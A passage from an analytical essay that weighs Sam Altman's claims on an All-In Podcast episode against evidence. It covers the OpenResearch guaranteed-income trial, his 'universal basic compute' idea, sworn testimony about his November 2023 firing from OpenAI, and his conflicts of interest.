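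These estimates have changed since the first version. The July 2024 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), reported that income fell by $1,500 a year and employment by 2.0 percentage points. A later version put the income loss at about $2,000, and the September 2025 revision reported falls of $1,800 in income and 3.9 points in employment. The employment estimate depends heavily on the data source. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points and state payroll records alone show 6.6, but the records miss gig work and the researchers could match only about two-thirds of participants to them. The preferred estimate of 4.1 points combines both sources and has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The drop in recipients' own income is even less certain because the fall in wages that accounts for most of it is not statistically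 significant at the usual 5% level.

The money did not bring lasting improvements in health. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large reductions in stress and better access to food, but these soon faded. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and their mental health and general happiness were no better after the first year. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients spent the money mainly on housing, food and cars, and that their net worth hardly changed because extra debt offset their extra savings.

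Most recipients neither gave up work nor created much that was new, which answers the question Altman asked in 2016. Whether they made "good decisions" depends on what the money was for. It failed to raise earnings or improve health, but it let poor people live a little better and work a little less, which is apparently what they wanted. The extra cost to the state was small, about 4 cents in lost tax for each dollar paid out. A companion study that Miller lists in *New Research* found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

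Other trials have produced better results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found an average rise of 0.8 points in employment across 30 randomised American pilots, though many were small or paid much less. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and argues that cash strengthens employment, but it comes from an advocacy group and mixes randomised trials with weaker evidence. OpenResearch's own data show why a control group matters. Employment among recipients rose from 58% to 72% during the programme, but OpenResearch's *Key Findings* shows that it also rose from 59% to 74% in the control group, who got $50, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

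### What the trial cannot show about AI

The trial is good evidence about a temporary supplement for young, low-income Americans at a time when jobs were plentiful and wages were rising. Altman was interested in a future in which AI has destroyed many jobs. If people have no work, the usual worry that cash will make them stop working matters much less than whether they can live well for decades on a payment that replaces their wages. The trial could not test this because it only supplemented incomes for three years. Recipients also knew when the money would end, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs.

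A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties were too few to affect rents, prices or wages. A universal payment could affect all three, and Vivalt and colleagues say effects at that scale need further research. The trial also required no tax increase. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2024.

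### A slice of GPT-7

Altman told the hosts that 2016 was a long time ago and that he now wondered about something "more like universal basic compute". Everybody would get a slice of GPT-7's compute, which they could resell. He called this a "productivity slice", as opposed to dollars. He was thinking aloud, and the hosts moved on to his firing without asking how it would work.

Because people can resell their slice, universal basic compute is a basic income that rises and falls with the price of compute. Suppose a slice is 100 million tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one) and tokens sell for $10 per million. Someone with no use for the slice can sell it for $1,000, the same as the monthly payment in the trial. Someone who uses all of it gives up the $1,000 that a buyer would have paid. Apart from the trouble of selling, both are as well off as if they had received $1,000 in cash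 and could buy tokens at the market price.

In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year. At that rate, a fixed allowance of compute worth $1,000 a month would be worth $100 a month a year later. But a "slice" suggests a share of the total, which would hold its value better. If *C* is the amount of compute set aside for the public, *p* its price and *N* the number of people, each person's share is worth *pC*/*N*. A tenfold fall in price doesn't change that value if the amount of compute also grows tenfold.

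If OpenAI had divided all of its 2025 revenue, about $13 billion, among American adults, each would have received about $49 for the year. Matching the trial's $12,000 would take an AI business almost 250 times as large. Altman was imagining a future like that, but either AI companies or taxpayers would still have to pay for the chips and electricity. If the companies paid, it would amount to a tax in kind.

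The best argument for universal basic compute is that it gives everyone a stake in production. If AI takes over people's work, income will move from workers to the owners of compute, and giving everyone a share of the compute would return some of it. The payment would rise as AI became more valuable, without a legislature having to vote for an increase. A share would also guarantee access if compute became scarce, although this would be worth little to poor people if they had to sell their share to pay the rent.

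The main objection is that most people who depended on the scheme would have to sell their compute to pay for rent and food, so their income would vary with a market they could not control. It would also depend on one supplier. OpenAI could change the terms, or a competitor's better model could make a slice of GPT-7 nearly worthless. Shares in many companies would offer a similar stake with less risk. Altman proposed roughly that in 2021, when he suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, taxing land at the same rate, and dividing the proceeds among all adult Americans.

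Altman has kept returning to the idea of sharing compute without settling on it. In the February 2025 essay he was open to a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but thought that driving down the cost of AI might achieve the same thing. That July, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he suggested dividing part of the world's output of tokens equally among its people, who could sell their shares or pool them. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, which is closer to his 2021 plan. It later offered $1 million in grants for work on such policies, along with up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

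## The firing of November 2023: Altman's account and the later testimony

When the All-In Podcast's hosts asked what had happened in November, Altman said he was in a Las Vegas hotel room for the Formula One weekend. He got a text one night and joined a call with the board the next day, "and then that was that". He spent a few hours in an "absolute fugue state" while his phone vibrated constantly, and flew home that afternoon. By the evening he felt fairly happy about doing AGI research somewhere else. The next morning he spoke to a couple of directors about coming back. He was upset and unsure, but agreed because he loved OpenAI and the people there. The board then hired "a different interim CEO", whom he praised without naming.

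Altman disagreed strongly with the directors' decisions but said he had "never once doubted their integrity or commitment" to safe AGI. He did not say why they had fired him. When the board fired him, it said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023), but none of the hosts mentioned that charge. Calacanis came closest when he asked whether the directors distrusted Altman because of his outside deals. Altman replied that device and chip ventures would belong to OpenAI, but he did not say whether the directors had distrusted him.

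### From 16 to 22 November

The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, worked at the company. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document on Thursday 16 November 2023 that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

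In a timeline posted on X the next evening, Brockman wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call for noon on Friday. On that call, with every director except Brockman present, Sutskever told Altman the board was firing him. At 12:23 p.m., Brockman learned on a separate call that he would lose his board seat but keep his job. He resigned within hours.

The timeline agrees with what Altman told the hosts about the text and the call. It does not support his statement that the directors "removed Greg from the board and then fired me", because Altman got the news first. The directors may have formally decided to remove Brockman first, but four votes out of six were a majority in either order. Brockman was not on Altman's call, so he presumably learned about it from Altman.

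That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other.

Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him things were going "directionally very bad" and that the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night. He asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This fits his account on the podcast, but both statements are his own. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

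Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

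By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were leaving the board, while D'Angelo stayed. According to Robison (2023), Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

### What the witnesses said under oath

The best evidence about the directors' reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Lawyers for both sides could question the witnesses, all of whom had something to gain or lose. The table also lists the main unsworn accounts, including a review by the law firm WilmerHale for OpenAI's new board.

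| Who | Under oath? | What they saw themselves | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Yes, October 2025 and May 2026 | The board's discussions and some of Altman's conduct | Owns OpenAI shares, runs a competing company, thinks OpenAI pays his legal fees |
| Murati | Yes, by deposition | Altman's conduct towards her | Founded a competing company |
| Toner and McCauley | Yes, by deposition | Altman's dealings with the board | Defending their own votes |
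| Altman | Yes, May 2026 | His own conduct and the call on 17 November | A defendant whose job was at risk |
| WilmerHale | No | Nothing directly; it read documents and interviewed people | OpenAI's new directors hired it |
| Taylor and Summers | No | Nothing before the firing | Defending their decision to keep Altman |
| Brockman's 2023 timeline | No | His own call, but not Altman's | Altman's ally, with a large stake in OpenAI |

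Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He wanted the board to dismiss Altman, and he sent the directors the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

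Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". One claim was that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied firing Altman and says he asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not withdraw his criticism of Altman.

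Sutskever did have some firsthand knowledge. He said Altman had told him and his eventual successor, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was also a personal grievance, since the memo accused Altman of pitting Pachocki against Sutskever. Two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) published the message.

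Murati gave the most specific example of a false statement. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before OpenAI's safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and he gave a different account. Sutskever's memo includes the same episode, but he heard about it from Murati, so she is still the only witness. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

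Murati stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related", and she had supported Altman's return within days of his removal. Toner sharply criticized this, saying Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Both women could speak directly about how Altman treated the board, but they relied partly on Sutskever and Murati for what happened among the executives, so the four accounts are less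 independent than they appear. Shivon Zilis, a former director who did not take part in the vote, also testified to concerns about Altman's candour, but she has four children with Musk.

Altman denied being dishonest. According to Quartz (2026), he told the court that the firing felt like an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little explanation beyond his lack of candour. He had been much more generous to the directors on the podcast. He may have felt betrayed by people whose motives he respected, but his situation had also changed by 2026, when he was a defendant and Musk was asking the court to remove him.

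The court did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. His main claim was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so even a ruling on the merits might not have decided whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

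### The review and the public argument

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, two months before the podcast. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had the authority to fire him but his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Both accounts contradict the board's original announcement, which referred to "a deliberative review process".

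The firm saw more evidence than any one witness, but OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm handled the allegations of lying. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. GeekWire reported that Altman and Microsoft executives had texted about possible directors during the crisis, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence.

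The summary ruled out product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as reasons for the firing. Toner agrees about the pace, having written when she left that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She has accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety procedures, but that complaint is about his honesty and does not imply that a particular product was unsafe.

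In late May 2024, less than three weeks after the podcast, Toner gave her reasons publicly, telling *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied to the board. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experience showed why AI companies should not govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims and had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also pointed out that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for months. That is relevant to how much the launch mattered, but it does not contradict Toner's statement that nobody told the board about it beforehand. Her sworn account two years later largely matched her interview.

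Toner's accusation that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board is harder to judge. She said he did it because of a paper she had co-written in October 2023, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported her removal. So there was a case for removing her whether or not Altman lied.

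Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a detailed account in March 2025. At Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer read him two of her statements about his thinking. He confirmed one, that he had waited for a board that might replace Altman, but denied the other, that he had expected employees to cheer. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Her reporting is useful, but its claims about people's private expectations need confirmation from those people.

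### The culture-clash theory

A host asked whether directors with only nonprofit experience had clashed with those from startups. Altman began to say there had always been culture clashes, then broke off and talked about the directors' commitment to safety. After he left, Sacks told listeners there was "clearly" some sort of culture clash, but admitted he knew no more than that.

The theory does not fit the directors who voted to fire Altman. D'Angelo had co-founded Quora and been Facebook's chief technology officer. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and led its research, and McCauley had a background in technology companies. Only Toner resembled the directors the host had in mind. Much of the evidence came from Murati, a senior executive at OpenAI.

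A disagreement of that kind did appear after the firing. Sutskever recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who had voted with her, thought she was wrong in the circumstances. But they were arguing about whether to bring Altman back even if the board lost its authority, which does not explain why the four directors had agreed to dismiss him.

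### Altman's equity and the Startup Fund

Altman said he held no equity because most directors had to be disinterested, which fits the makeup of the board in November 2023. Two of the six directors, Sutskever and Brockman, held OpenAI shares, and Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial. If Altman had also held shares, only three directors would have been disinterested, which is not a majority.

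Altman had a small indirect interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity and not mentioning this interest, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Altman had also been the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that used money from Microsoft and other investors to back young AI companies. Toner said he had not told the board. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. A regulatory filing shows that he gave up control in March 2024, about six weeks before the podcast. The hosts did not ask about the fund. Even if he stood to make nothing from it, the directors needed to know he owned it to decide for themselves whether he was disinterested.

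In September 2024, as OpenAI prepared to restructure, news reports said the board was considering giving Altman 7% of the company. He told employees there was no plan for a giant stake. The October 2025 restructuring gave him no shares, and Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) confirmed that he had no direct equity in OpenAI as of May 2026.

Under the new structure, the company's directors can still dismiss the chief executive, as the directors did in 2023. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can replace the company's directors. Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so the foundation provides little outside oversight. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the foundation's safety committee to stop a model's release.

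### His investments in other companies

Altman's statement that device and chip projects would belong to OpenAI has largely proved correct. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a device company that Jony Ive had co-founded, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. That October it announced a plan to develop its own chips with Broadcom. But Altman also had personal investments in the device maker Humane and the chip maker Cerebras.

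Both were on a list Molo showed the court of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. At the end of 2025 Altman's largest stakes were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. His stake in Cerebras was only $3.2 million, although the company had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

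Altman's stake in Helion is his most serious conflict of interest. At the $5.4 billion valuation set by private investors, it would be about 31% of the company. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, his share of the benefit could be worth about $31 million, and he has no OpenAI shares that would lose value. If he had taken equity in OpenAI, as he wished he had, he would have had a direct financial reason to get OpenAI a good price.

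Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024, and that he did not sign it. But in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and he had vouched for the deal. He also chaired Helion's board while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the companies explored a larger deal.

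A week after the podcast, OpenAI announced a content partnership with Reddit. Altman's stake had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public that March. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, an arrangement he called a standard recusal. He had sold a stake in Reddit by the end of 2025.

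Recusal keeps an executive out of a decision, but it works less well when he has already recommended the deal or his staff are negotiating it. The trial did not establish that OpenAI overpaid any of these companies. In May 2026 ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a House committee asked Altman how the company prevents conflicts of interest.
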